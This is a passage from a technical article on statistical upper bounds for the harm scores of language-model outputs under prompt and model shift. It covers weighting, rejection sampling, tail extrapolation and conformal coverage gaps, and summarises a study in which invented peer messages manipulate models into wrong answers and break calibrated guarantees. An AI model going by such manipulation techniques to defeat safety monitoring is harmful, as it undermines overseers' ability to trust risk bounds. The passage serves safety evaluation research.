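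The kernel's Gaussian shape is part of the problem. At h = 0.2, each rewording has a kernel value of 0.29, so rejection sampling discards 71% of them even though all are equally close to the target. The developer can avoid this by deciding beforehand to cap the kernel at 0.29, which lowers k_max to 0.29. Rejection sampling then keeps every rewording. To keep 299 prompts on average, the developer would need to start with 15 times that many with the cap and 52 times that many without it.

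Pournaderi studies capped weights when the new population is given, where the cap introduces a bias that needs correcting. A developer who chooses the neighbourhood doesn't need this correction, because the capped kernel defines a slightly different Q.

The trade-off gets worse as prompts near the target vary in more independent directions. There are probably far fewer of these directions than the several hundred dimensions of an embedding. Suppose there are D of them and the source's prompts are spread evenly around the target. The total Gaussian kernel weight is then proportional to h^D, so halving the bandwidth h divides it by 2^D. Squaring a Gaussian kernel gives another Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h/√2, so the sum of the squared weights is smaller than the total weight by a factor of 2^(D/2). The effective sample size is therefore 2^(D/2) times the expected number of prompts kept.

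| Directions D | Prompts kept after halving h | Effective sample size divided by expected number kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 1,024 |

With ten directions, an effective sample size of 640 would mean that rejection sampling keeps only 20 prompts. The neighbourhood would also be wider than the bandwidth suggests, because its typical prompt lies about h√D, or 3.2 bandwidths, from the target. A box kernel whose prompts have the same average squared distance from the target would keep about 65 times as many prompts as the Gaussian one. (All the figures on kernel width are calculations under these assumptions, not published results.)

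As its radius shrinks, a box kernel still loses prompts at the same rate. The developer can slow the loss by measuring similarity with a few chosen features, such as the topic and whether the user asks for quantities. The neighbourhood will then include prompts that differ from the target in the features left out.

### A planning rule

The share of source prompts that rejection sampling would keep is the average of k/k_max over the source. The developer can estimate it by embedding a sample of prompts, without running the model or scoring anything. Dividing the minimum number of prompts for an unweighted high-confidence bound by this share gives the number of source prompts needed on average. The number kept varies by chance, so the developer should add a margin. The margin used in the table gives a roughly 95% chance of reaching the minimum.

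| Quantile, at 95% confidence | Minimum kept | Expected number to plan for | Source prompts if 4% are kept | Source prompts if 0.4% are kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 73 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 329 | 8,200 | 82,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3,087 | 77,000 | 770,000 |

The pool of 10,000 corresponds to the 4% column.

A developer who plans ahead needs to score only the source prompts that rejection sampling keeps. Rejection sampling doesn't use the scores, so the developer can apply it before running the model. The developer would go through a log of unscored traffic until 299 prompts are kept, then generate and score outputs for those alone. The kept prompts are independent draws from Q, so the guarantee covers the traffic the log was sampled from, not just the log. If the target changes later, however, the developer will probably have to score new prompts.

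Direct weighting sometimes needs fewer prompts than this rule, but a developer can't count on that in advance. Valid bounds for the weighted quantile can need more. In Pournaderi's example, with weights of at most 4, a 95% quantile and 95% confidence, the sharper of the two bounds compared needs at least 1,100 calibration points before it gives a useful threshold. Rejection sampling would need about 240 on average to keep the required 59.

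### Extrapolating beyond the data

A developer with too few prompts can assume a shape for the upper tail and extrapolate. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, provides a standard choice. For many distributions, the amount y by which a score exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, under which

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

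The scale σ measures the typical size of an excess. The tail index ξ describes how quickly large excesses become rare: a positive value means a heavy tail, zero an exponential one, and a negative value a tail with an upper limit. If a share p of outputs exceeds u, the estimated quantile for a smaller share α is

u + (σ/ξ) · [(p/α)^ξ − 1].

The developer can use this formula for any α, including levels far beyond the data. But the result is no longer distribution-free, because it depends on the assumed shape and on an estimate of ξ.

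Zhou (2026) argues in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that that estimate is fragile. Zhou tested whether the tail index can distinguish models whose average toxicity is similar, both overall and over their worst tenth of outputs. The study used four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and 30,000 prompts per condition from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings. Each model wrote one completion per prompt, which the Detoxify classifier scored from 0 to 1. Zhou set the sample size and the criteria for a positive result before the full runs, and three apparent findings failed those criteria.

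In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left 100 scores above the 95% threshold, adding noise to one model's input embeddings seemed to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The Pareto shape had passed a goodness-of-fit test throughout the pilot, so passing such a test doesn't make the tail index estimate reliable.

The limited scale caused another false result. With the 95% threshold, all four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices between 0.9 and 1.2. But many toxic outputs scored close to the maximum of 1, and the Pareto distribution fitted badly for three of the four models. Zhou then converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. With a 99% threshold on the new scale, the Pareto distribution fitted all four models, and the indices were between −0.18 and 0. Harm judges that score from 0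 to 1 could cause the same problem, and judges that give only round numbers would cause another, because the Pareto distribution is continuous.

The third false result was a difference between two models that met the main criteria at only one of five thresholds from 95% to 99%, the 97% threshold. One model's estimated index varied so much between thresholds that this difference could easily have been noise. After a check for stability across thresholds, none of the six pairs of models showed a reliable difference.

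The evidence against a difference between the models is limited. Only one pair of models had averages similar enough for the comparison Zhou wanted, and the test would have detected a difference of the minimum size less than half the time. Zhou also did not test the accuracy of extrapolated quantiles, which depend heavily on the index. In the pilot, the 95% confidence interval for the index of the model without added noise ran from 0.235 to 1.004. With σ held fixed, extrapolating from the 95% quantile would put the 99.9% quantile nearly eight times as far above the threshold at the upper end of that interval as at the lower end.

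Zhou requires at least 500 scores above the threshold before estimating the index, which means 10,000 prompts from the neighbourhood at a 95% threshold. With that many, the largest score is already a 95%-confidence bound on the 99.97% quantile, with no assumption about the tail. A rough estimate for one model may need less data than a comparison between two, but 46 kept prompts are far too few for either. A developer with only 46 can report a bound on the 93.7% quantile, and should label any figure for a higher quantile as an estimate that depends on the assumed tail.

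## When the weights must be estimated

No kernel describes the poison-control charity's callers, and the developer has only an unscored sample of their questions. Suppose toxicologists provide the harm scores and have no time to rate more answers. The developer must then estimate how much more common each scored prompt is among the callers than in general traffic.

### Weights from a classifier

The usual method, which Tibshirani and colleagues used in the airfoil experiment, is to train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. The developer pools n calibration prompts with m of the callers' questions and trains the classifier on their embeddings. Write g(x) for the probability it gives that prompt x is a calibration prompt. If these probabilities are correct, Bayes' rule gives

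(1 − g(x)) / g(x) = m·q(x) / (n·p(x)),

where p and q are the densities of prompts in general traffic and among the callers. The weight is therefore

w(x) = q(x)/p(x) = (n/m) · (1 − g(x))/g(x).

With 10,000 calibration prompts and 5,000 questions, a prompt with g = 0.2 gets a weight of 2 × 4 = 8, so such prompts are eight times as common among callers as in general traffic. When the two collections are the same size, the formula reduces to 1/g − 1, the version that Park and colleagues use.

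### Where the estimates go wrong

A classifier can sort prompts well and still give poor probabilities, and the formula magnifies small errors when g is close to zero. When the collections are the same size, lowering g from 0.51 to 0.50 raises the weight from 0.96 to 1, but lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the weight from 49 to 99. The prompts with the smallest g are the most typical of the callers, so the largest errors affect the prompts that matter most.

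Overfitting makes this worse, because a flexible classifier can become nearly certain about its training examples. Rejection sampling keeps about one prompt in b, where b is the largest weight. A single prompt with g = 0.001 has a weight of 999, which would leave the developer with about 10 of 10,000 prompts. This probably explains why Park and colleagues got sets containing all 1,000 labels on altered ImageNet photographs.

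Reweighting can't add prompts that are missing from general traffic, but the bound still has to cover them. Suppose 2% of callers write in Spanish and the calibration set is entirely in English. If the model's answers to the Spanish prompts are all harmful, then at least 2% of its outputs are harmful, and a 99% bound computed from the English prompts is wrong.

Developers often clip large weights, replacing any weight above a limit with the limit. This keeps b small but changes the population. Suppose the known weights in the pool of 10,000, 25 for the rewordings and 6.25 for the related questions, are also correct for the callers. Clipping at 10 lowers the rewordings' share of the population from 50% to 29%. If 3.5% of answers to rewordings score above some threshold and no other answers do, the clipped weights put 1% of outputs above it instead of the true 1.75%. This change is an error,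 unlike a cap on a chosen kernel, because the callers are the population of interest.

### Intervals around the weights

Park and colleagues deal with uncertain weights by computing an interval for each one and then assuming the worst case within the intervals. They use the classifier only to sort prompts into groups:

1. Divide the range of the classifier's weights into K bins, each with the same number of calibration prompts. They use ten.
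2. Using prompts that the classifier was not trained on, count the share of each collection that falls in each bin.
3. Compute Clopper–Pearson limits for each share.
4. Divide the limits to get the lowest and highest weight compatible with the counts.

For example, suppose the top bin holds 1,000 of 10,000 calibration prompts and 3,000 of 5,000 callers' questions. The estimated weight is 60%/10% = 6. Let δ_w be the allowed probability that any of the intervals misses, here 2.5%. Ten bins have 40 limits in total, so each gets an error probability of δ_w/40. The bin's share of general traffic then lies between about 9.1% and 11.0%, and its share of the callers between 57.7% and 62.2%. The weight is therefore between 5.2 and 6.9. (Park and colleagues divide δ_w by 20 instead, which seems to count the two ends of each interval as one.)

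To test a threshold t, the developer sets each prompt's weight to the top of its interval if the output scores above t, and to the bottom otherwise. This is the worst case because it makes harmful outputs as common as the intervals allow. The developer then applies rejection sampling with b set to the highest upper limit, followed by the binomial rule with error probability δ_C. The bound fails only if an interval misses its weight or the binomial rule fails, so it holds with probability at least 1 − δ_w − δ_C. Splitting a 5% error probability equally between δ_w and δ_C raises the minimum number of kept prompts for the 99% quantile from 299 to 368.

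This worst case is somewhat too pessimistic. The true weights average 1 over general traffic, so they can't all be at the unfavourable ends of their intervals. Park and colleagues considered adding this constraint but found the resulting maximisation hard to solve exactly.

Their image experiments separate the effect of the bins from the effect of the intervals. The table gives averages over 100 trials with an allowed error rate of 10%.

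| Images | Bins only: error | Bins only: labels per set | Bins and intervals: error | Bins and intervals: labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 10.5% | 26 | 7.8% | 40 |
| Infographics | 10.7% | 177 | 7.8% | 216 |
| ImageNet, blurred or noisy | 9.5% | 16 | 6.1% | 36 |
| ImageNet, adversarially altered | 7.4% | 8 | 4.9% | 14 |

Replacing the classifier's raw weights with averages over bins was enough to make the ImageNet sets useful. But without intervals, the average error exceeded the limit for sketches, infographics and paintings. With intervals, it stayed within the limit for every shift, but the sets were larger. Even when the test images came from the same mixture as the calibration images, the intervals increased the average set size from 11 labels to 17.

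Park and colleagues also tried a synthetic problem with an allowed error of 1%, which corresponds to a 99% quantile. The inputs had 2,048 dimensions, and the two distributions differed only in their spread along one dimension. With the true weights, rejection sampling worked as intended. With raw classifier weights, the error fell almost to zero because the sets were far too large. Adding bins and intervals gave sets of a more reasonable size and still kept the error below 1%.

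### What the intervals assume

A bin's counts determine only the average weight of the prompts in it. To treat the interval as valid for each individual prompt, Park and colleagues assume that both densities are nearly constant within every bin. For a prompt x in bin B, they require

∫_B |p(x) − p(x′)| dx′ ≤ E

and the same for q, where E is a number that the developer must supply. They widen the intervals accordingly. With p_low, p_high, q_low and q_high for the Clopper–Pearson limits on the bin's two shares, the weight lies between

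(q_low − E)/(p_high + E) and (q_high + E)/(p_low − E).

If E is at least p_low, the upper limit is infinite.

Suppose the assumption fails in the example's top bin, which contains 200 rewordings with a true weight of 16 and 800 other prompts with a true weight of 3.5. The average is 6, so the counts look the same as before, but every prompt's true weight lies outside the interval from 5.2 to 6.9. If only rewordings draw harmful answers, these answers are more than twice as common among callers as the supposed worst case allows. An interval wide enough for both groups would require E of about 0.05, fifty times the 0.001 that Park and colleagues used.

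The bins can also hide a gap in the calibration set. Each bin has the same number of calibration prompts, so the callers' Spanish questions would share the top bin with English calibration prompts and would only raise those prompts' weights. If the Spanish questions had their own bin, it would contain no calibration prompts, so its upper weight would be infinite and the bound would be 1.0, the only safe value.

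If the densities change gradually, small enough bins are guaranteed to satisfy the assumption, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the dimension. Cutting each of 300 embedding dimensions in half once gives about 10^90 bins. Binning by the classifier's output avoids this growth but isn't guaranteed to satisfy the assumption. Park and colleagues say that there is no systematic way to choose E, and that estimating it is intractable in 2,048 dimensions. Their error rates stayed within the limit on the images they tested even with E = 0, but this doesn't show how to choose E for prompts.

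The guarantee is therefore only partly distribution-free. It still holds at every sample size and for any shape of the score distribution, but it now depends on an assumption about the prompt distribution that the developer can't check.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No method can remove the assumption altogether. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves that any method with a finite-sample, high-confidence guarantee under every possible covariate shift is uninformative. The result concerns prediction sets for continuous data. Applied to an upper bound on a harm score, with α = 1% and δ = 5%, it means that for almost any score below the maximum, such as 0.999, the bound can fall below that score in at most 6% of calibration sets. This holds even if the model's outputs nearly always score close to zero.

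To see why, suppose that harmful answers depend on a detail of the wording too fine to detect from 10,000 prompts, and that all the callers' questions contain it. Covariate shift holds, since each prompt has the same distribution of scores in both populations, and the correct weights exist. But the developer's data look the same as they would if the callers were harmless. A valid bound must be close to 1.0 in the harmful case, and because the developer can't distinguish the two cases from the data, it must be close to 1.0 in both. Assuming that densities are smooth rules out details this fine.

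Qiu and colleagues therefore settle for a guarantee that becomes exact only as the sample grows. Their method, PredSet-1Step, estimates both the weights and the probability, given the prompt, that an output exceeds the threshold. It combines the two estimates in a way that makes the remaining error depend on the product of their errors, so a good estimate of one can partly make up for a poor estimate of the other.

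The error in the confidence level is typically of order n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two estimators' convergence rates. If both estimators converge at the rate n^(−1/2), about as fast as a simple average, the error is of order n^(−1/4), or 0.1 for 10,000 prompts. If both converge at the slower rate n^(−1/3), it is of order 0.46. These figures aren't predictions, because each is multiplied by an unknown constant, but there is little reason to trust a nominal 95% confidence level at this sample size.

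### Correcting a whole band of quantiles

Zollo and colleagues extended the intervals to bands that cover every quantile. Their method for shifted prompts, part of *Prompt Risk Control*, has five steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute an interval for each weight, as Park and colleagues do, then use the midpoint as the estimated weight.
2. Apply rejection sampling with the estimated weights, which gives a sample from a distribution close to the callers'.
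3. Compute a band from the kept scores, as Snell and colleagues do.
4. Lower the band's curve to allow for errors in the weights.
5. Use the lowered curve to bound a quantile, an average over the worst outputs, or another measure of risk.

The fourth step is new. If the widest weight interval has width ε, and ε is less than 1, the curve moves down by

ε/(1 − ε).

(The published formula then takes the minimum of the result and zero, which must be a slip for the maximum.)

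The correction is the same size at every quantile, so it weakens bounds on high quantiles much more. At ε = 0.1, the curve moves down by 11 percentage points. To bound the median, the developer finds the point where the original curve reaches 61%, which is usually possible. But to bound the 99% quantile, the original curve would have to reach 110%, which is impossible. A bound below 1.0 on the 99% quantile is possible only if ε is at most about 0.0099.

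### The red-team experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on Flan-T5-XXL with a single system prompt chosen in advance. They had 40,000 scored prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and 38,961 unscored prompts from a red-team dataset, in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. They used 8,000 prompts to train the classifier, sorted the rest into five bins, and set E to 0.00001. They allowed a 5% chance of failure for the weights and 5% for the band, which gave 90% confidence in the bound on the median toxicity of responses to red-team prompts.

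| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from the scored prompts, without correction | 0.00078 |
| Bound corrected for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out red-team prompts | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was too low, but only by 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which has no practical importance. The result is therefore weak evidence that the correction was needed. The corrected bound held, but it was about 19 times the measured value. This shows how much the correction can loosen the bound even at the median, where the effect should be smallest.

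A high quantile would have been out of reach. Suppose, as the most favourable case, that the two collections had been identically distributed, with about 35,000 prompts from each left after training the classifier and a fifth of each in every bin. The weight intervals would then run from about 0.95 to 1.06, a width of 0.11, and the curve would move down by 12 percentage points. No quantile above about 87% could have a bound below 1.0. Reaching 99% would take over four million prompts from each collection. (These figures are calculations from the published settings, not results from the experiment.)

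For a single high quantile, the worst case of Park and colleagues is much less conservative than the band correction, because it multiplies the share of harmful outputs by a factor instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points. If the top of every interval is at most r times the bottom, the worst case multiplies the odds of exceeding the threshold by at most r². For intervals from 0.95 to 1.06, r² is about 1.25, so apart from sampling error, any threshold that 0.8% of outputs exceed would pass as a bound on the 99% quantile. A developer who needs only that quantile should therefore use the worst case at each threshold, and use the band correction only for measures that average over many quantiles.

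### Fitting the weights on the calibration prompts

Developers often use the same calibration prompts to train the classifier and to compute the bound. Pournaderi shows in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that this can help in large samples, even though the weights then depend on the sample they are supposed to correct.

Suppose the calibration set happens to contain too many questions about bleach. A classifier trained on the same set overestimates how common these questions are in general traffic, so it gives them less weight, which cancels part of the excess. A classifier trained on other data can't make this adjustment.

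Pournaderi works out an example in which both populations follow a normal distribution with the same spread and different means. Let σ² be the variance of the coverage with the true weights, multiplied by the number of calibration points, and let γ measure how strongly an error in the estimated shift affects the share of scores below the threshold. Let λ be the size of the calibration set divided by the size of the unscored target sample. If a separate source sample as large as the calibration set provides the weights, the variance is

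σ² + γ²(λ + 1).

If the calibration set itself provides them, it is

σ² + γ²(λ − 1).

With twice as many unscored questions as calibration prompts, λ is 0.5, so the variance is lower than with the true weights. With 10,000 calibration prompts and 5,000 questions, λ is 2, and estimation increases the variance whether or not the developer reuses the calibration prompts, but the increase is only a third as large with reuse.

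To estimate the variance, Pournaderi recommends a bootstrap that resamples the calibration prompts together with their scores, resamples the target prompts, and refits the weights each time. Keeping the weights fixed gives the wrong variance. For instance, if estimating the weights on separate data raises the variance by half, a bound that ignores the increase will fail about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

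These results apply to large samples and to simple models of the weights that include the true weights, such as a logistic classifier with a limited number of features. They don't cover every neural network a developer might train on embeddings. Pournaderi also leaves open whether a finite-sample guarantee could use the lower variance.

### What still holds in finite samples

A classifier trained on separate data is a fixed function of the prompt, so the developer can use its weights as a kernel. Every finite-sample guarantee for known weights then applies exactly to the population those weights define, which may differ from the callers. The developer can clip the weights and keep these guarantees, as long as the limit is fixed in advance. Clipping also provides the upper limit that rejection sampling and the betting test need.

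Pournaderi bounds how far this population is from the callers, at any sample size. The share of scores below a threshold differs between the two populations by at most half the average absolute error of the weights, after the weights are scaled to average 1. This guarantees a difference below one percentage point only if the average error is under 0.02, or 2% of the average weight. The bound is less conservative than the band correction, which depends on the widest interval, but the developer doesn't know the average error.

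Scoring some of the callers' questions would allow a direct check. Pournaderi proposes a test that measures the largest gap between the distribution function of these scores and that of the weighted calibration scores. Too large a gap means that the weights are wrong or that the same prompts no longer produce the same scores. But the test is insensitive to rare outputs. With 300 scored questions, it can reliably detect only gaps larger than about 8 percentage points, and detecting a one-point gap would take more than 18,000 questions. The 300 questions would be more useful as a separate calibration set, since they are enough for an unweighted 99% bound.

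## When the same prompt no longer gives the same scores

Errors in the weights make a bound cover the wrong population of prompts. Even with perfect weights, a bound can fail if the same prompts start to draw worse answers. The weighted bounds all assume score stability, which means that for every prompt x and every threshold t,

P_cal(S ≤ t | X = x) = P_use(S ≤ t | X = x),

where S is the score and the subscripts stand for calibration and later use. The model may still answer the same prompt differently each time, as long as the distribution of the scores stays the same.

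### Stability by construction

Score stability holds automatically if the developer defines Q by reweighting P with a kernel and wants a guarantee only for the system that produced the calibration scores, with the same model, settings and judge. A draw from Q is then a source prompt that survives rejection sampling, together with the score it already had, so the distribution of scores for a given prompt is the same under P and Q. As explained earlier, a poor embedding doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

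But this guarantee applies to the system and its traffic at the time of calibration. A developer who wants to rely on the bound for the next six months has to assume the scores will stay stable.

### How stability can fail

A model update is the most obvious threat. After further training, the question about cleaners may draw a different mix of answers, and the old scores contain no information about the new mix. A new system prompt or a different conversation history can have the same effect. A user who asks about cleaners after ten messages of chemistry homework sends the same final prompt as someone who opens with that question, but the model reads all eleven messages. The developer can restore stability by treating the system prompt and the history as part of x, but the calibration set must then include such conversations.

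A new judge changes the scores even if the outputs stay the same. This is the easiest change to repair, since the new judge can rescore the stored outputs. (An unchanged judge that makes mistakes is a different problem, because its mistakes affect calibration and use alike.)

Details that the embedding drops become a problem when Q is a real population, such as the poison-control charity's callers, and the developer estimates the weights from embeddings. The guarantee then requires prompts with the same embedding to have the same score distribution in both populations. Suppose the embedding barely reflects whether a user asks for quantities, and that 10% of the relevant prompts in general traffic ask for them, compared with 50% among callers. If 2% of the answers to prompts asking for quantities score above some threshold and no other answers do, the share above it is 0.2% in general traffic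 and 1% among callers. Weights computed from the embedding can't correct this difference.

Users may also pick prompts because they draw bad answers. In an earlier example, one of 200 wordings always drew the worst possible answer, with a score of 1.0, and accounted for 0.5% of outputs. If someone posts that wording on a forum and it grows to 5% of the prompts near the target, 5% of outputs score 1.0. Score stability still holds, because each wording has the same score distribution as before. But the mix of prompts near the target has changed in response to the scores, and weighting the old traffic with a kernel still gives the old mix. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each input separately would hold under any covariate shift but is harder to obtain.

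Retries have a similar effect. If each answer has a 1% chance of exceeding the bound, a user who regenerates it ten times has a 9.6% chance of seeing at least one that does. The share of all outputs above the bound is still 1%, so the guarantee holds, but it is a poor guide to the highest score a persistent user can get.

### Certifying a higher level to allow for change

A developer who expects small changes can build in a margin. Let F_cal(t) be the share of the neighbourhood's outputs that score at or below t under calibration conditions, and F_use(t) the same share in use. Assume that

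F_cal(t) − F_use(t) ≤ ε at every threshold t.

The developer computes a high-confidence bound B on the quantile at level τ + ε instead of τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, B is at least that quantile, so F_cal(B) is at least τ + ε. Since F_use(B) is lower than F_cal(B) by at most ε, it is at least τ, and B is a valid bound on the τ-quantile in use. The allowance ε only has to cover changes for the worse, because a model that becomes safer makes F_use larger.

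For the 99% quantile at 95% confidence, the margin has this cost:

| Allowed change ε | Level to certify | Minimum number of prompts from Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 332 |
| 0.0025 | 99.25% | 398 |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 598 |
| 0.009 | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01 or more | 100% or more | impossible |

At ε = 0.01, the possible change uses up the whole 1% allowance, so the only safe bound is the highest possible score. The pool of 10,000 prompts, of which rejection sampling keeps about 400, can tolerate a change of 0.25 percentage points.

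*When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, adapts a similar result from Cauchois and colleagues. It assumes that the total variation distance between the score distributions in calibration and in use is at most r. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of scores. If a share β of scores falls below the threshold in calibration, the share guaranteed to fall below it in use is only max(0, β − r).

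The developer could instead assume that scores above any threshold become at most r times as common, and certify the level 1 − α/r. For a 99% bound, allowing for a doubling in the rate of harmful outputs requires 598 prompts, and allowing for a tenfold increase requires 2,995. Unlike the additive margin, this one is possible for any r, but it doesn't cover a kind of harmful answer that the model never gave before the change.

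Neither ε nor r can be learned from unscored prompts. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) therefore treats the two kinds of shift separately, reweighting for the change in the inputs, which is often observable, and allowing a bounded change in the conditional distribution, which it calls "not identifiable". The bound on this second change applies to almost every input individually. If each prompt's total variation distance is at most ε, averaging over a neighbourhood gives the ε in the table.

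### Models that see other models' answers

Experiments suggest that a change in context can use up far more than one percentage point. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. They then showed each model the same questions with an invented conversation in which six messages from "peers" all gave the same wrong answer. The score was one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

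With a 90% target, coverage across four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fell from 90% to 74%. In one run, 19.8% of the questions moved from below the threshold to above it, and 3.2% moved the other way. This net loss of 16.6 percentage points would require an ε of at least 0.166, more than the 10% miss rate the target allows. When the peers all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

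Weights can't repair the loss if x is only the question, because each question is equally common in both conditions, so every weight is 1. Including the conversation in x turns the change into a covariate shift. But Hu and Su argue that an attacker can choose a new conversation after seeing the defender's estimate, so there is no fixed Q to weight towards. Ordinary conversation histories are easier to handle because a developer can sample them from logs.

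The loss of coverage varied between models. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B, so a developer can't use another model's ε. The loss also varied between questions. An attacker who targeted only the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident reduced coverage on them from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. Monitoring coverage across all traffic could therefore miss a large failure near one target.

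The loss was 8.6 points at a 95% target and disappeared at 99%, where the threshold was so loose that almost every answer passed. The 99% result therefore doesn't show that high quantiles are robust. A harm bound close to 1.0 would still hold after a model update for the same reason.

Recalibrating on questions with the misleading conversations restored coverage to 90%, but it loosened the threshold, so prediction sets contained an average of 3.1 of the four options instead of 2.4. Recalibrating this way also requires the defender to know which questions will come with misleading conversations.

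### Changing the inference settings

A prompt's scores can change without an attacker. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and tasks fixed and changed two settings that operators often adjust: quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible answers. Three quantization modes and four temperatures gave twelve configurations.

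Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters in one configuration, with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. They calibrated the threshold for 90% coverage, either in that configuration or in one of the other eleven. The table gives average coverage over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Calibrated in the same configuration | Average of the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
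|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MobileActions, the fourth benchmark, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The effect varied widely between models and sometimes reversed, so the change in settings alone doesn't predict the loss of coverage. Pooling calibration scores from all twelve configurations didn't solve the problem either, and coverage on MMLU-Pro was 68.6%.

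The size of these losses probably doesn't carry over to harm ratings. Here the score is a probability, which temperature rescales directly. At a low temperature, a confident mistake leaves the correct answer with almost no probability, so the score can easily exceed a threshold set at a higher temperature. With harm ratings, temperature affects which outputs the model samples, but not how the judge scores them. The experiment does show that the temperature has to stay fixed as well as the model.

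A developer who knows the possible configurations can calibrate in each one and use the largest bound. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this preserves the next-output guarantee in every configuration. In nearly all their tests, the method restored coverage, but it produced larger prediction sets. The same reasoning works for high-confidence bounds. Twelve configurations would require 299 scored outputs each for the 99% quantile, or 3,588 in total, although the developer can reuse the same 299 prompts. The largest bound is at least as high as the correct configuration's bound, so the developer needs to divide δ by twelve only if all twelve bounds must hold at once.

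### The coverage-gap bound

A single ε treats all calibration scores as equally out of date. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, allow each one to differ from the new score by its own amount. The analyst fixes weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 in advance and computes the weighted conformal bound B, with a weight of 1 for the new output. Then, with no assumption about how the distributions are related,

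P(next score > B) ≤ α + Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σ wⱼ).

Z is the list of n calibration observations followed by the new one, Zⁱ is the same list with observation i and the new one swapped, and d_TV is the total variation distance. The sum is the coverage gap. If the observations are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the list's distribution, so the gap is zero. If they are independent, each distance in the sum is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of observation i and the new one.

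In the proof, we pick a position in the list at random, with probabilities equal to the normalised weights, and swap the observation there with the new one. If the new score was above B, then after the swap the score in the chosen position is above the weighted τ-quantile of the whole list. By the definition of a quantile, a position picked this way holds a score above that quantile with probability at most α if nothing is swapped. Swapping observation i changes this probability by at most d_TV(Z, Zⁱ), and averaging over the positions gives the sum.

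Giving suspect scores less weight can tighten the bound. Suppose a developer has 700 scores from a model's previous version and 300 from the current one, and the two score distributions are 2% apart in total variation. With equal weights, the bound limits the gap to 2.8 percentage points. Reducing the weight of the old scores to 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.75 points.

This is still a lot for a 99% bound. Only 0.25 points of the allowance remain, and the new output's share at infinity is 1/371, or 0.27%, so the bound is infinite. The developer would do better to drop the old scores, since 300 current ones are enough for a finite next-output bound. (These figures are calculations for this example, not published results.)

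Under a pure covariate shift, the earlier theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues is stronger, because the correct weights leave no gap. The new bound is for changes that weights can't correct. However, the developer can't compute the distances in the bound without scores from the system in use.

### Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* extends the coverage-gap bound to weights that depend on the data. The method estimates weights from embeddings with a classifier, as described earlier, and gives each new prompt the largest weight among the calibration prompts, so a single threshold applies to the whole target domain. This avoids the infinite bounds that very large weights on new prompts can cause, but it gives up the exact guarantee of weighted conformal prediction.

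In its place the paper proves that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of total variation distances between lists of scores. If the score distribution changes by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings, and the scores are independent given the embeddings, the loss is at most

2L × the expected weighted distance between the calibration embeddings and the new one.

So the prompts may come from very different domains, as long as prompts with similar embeddings have similar scores. But L is unknown. Suppose the calibration prompts are on average 0.32 away from the new prompt, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.95. To keep the loss below one percentage point, L would have to be less than 0.016. Then the probability of any set of scores could differ by at most 1.6 percentage points between two prompts one unit apart, which have a similarity of 0.5. That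 seems unlikely for harmful requests. The formula is also pessimistic, because it gives a positive loss even when the two domains are identical and the true loss is zero.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions on 17 subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For each of 16 open models, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, in all 272 combinations, with a coverage target of 90%. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% on some combinations, and for several models its median coverage was below 90%. The weighted method raised the median for every model and made severe failures less common, though it didn't eliminate them. Its prediction sets were modestly larger.

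Coverage improved most where ordinary calibration had failed most. The paper takes this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift and doesn't just enlarge every set. But raising all the thresholds by the same amount would also tend to help most where coverage is lowest, because coverage that is already high has little room to rise. Comparing the method with uniformly looser thresholds that give the same average set size would distinguish the two explanations.

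### Updating the level after violations

If someone scores each output soon after the model produces it, the developer can adjust the bound as the evidence comes in. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, combine this idea with similarity weights. Their method gives past prompts more weight when their embeddings are close to the current prompt's, and relies more on recent prompts when the current one is unlike anything before it. It takes a weighted quantile of the past scores as the bound and then updates the allowed share of violations:

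α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

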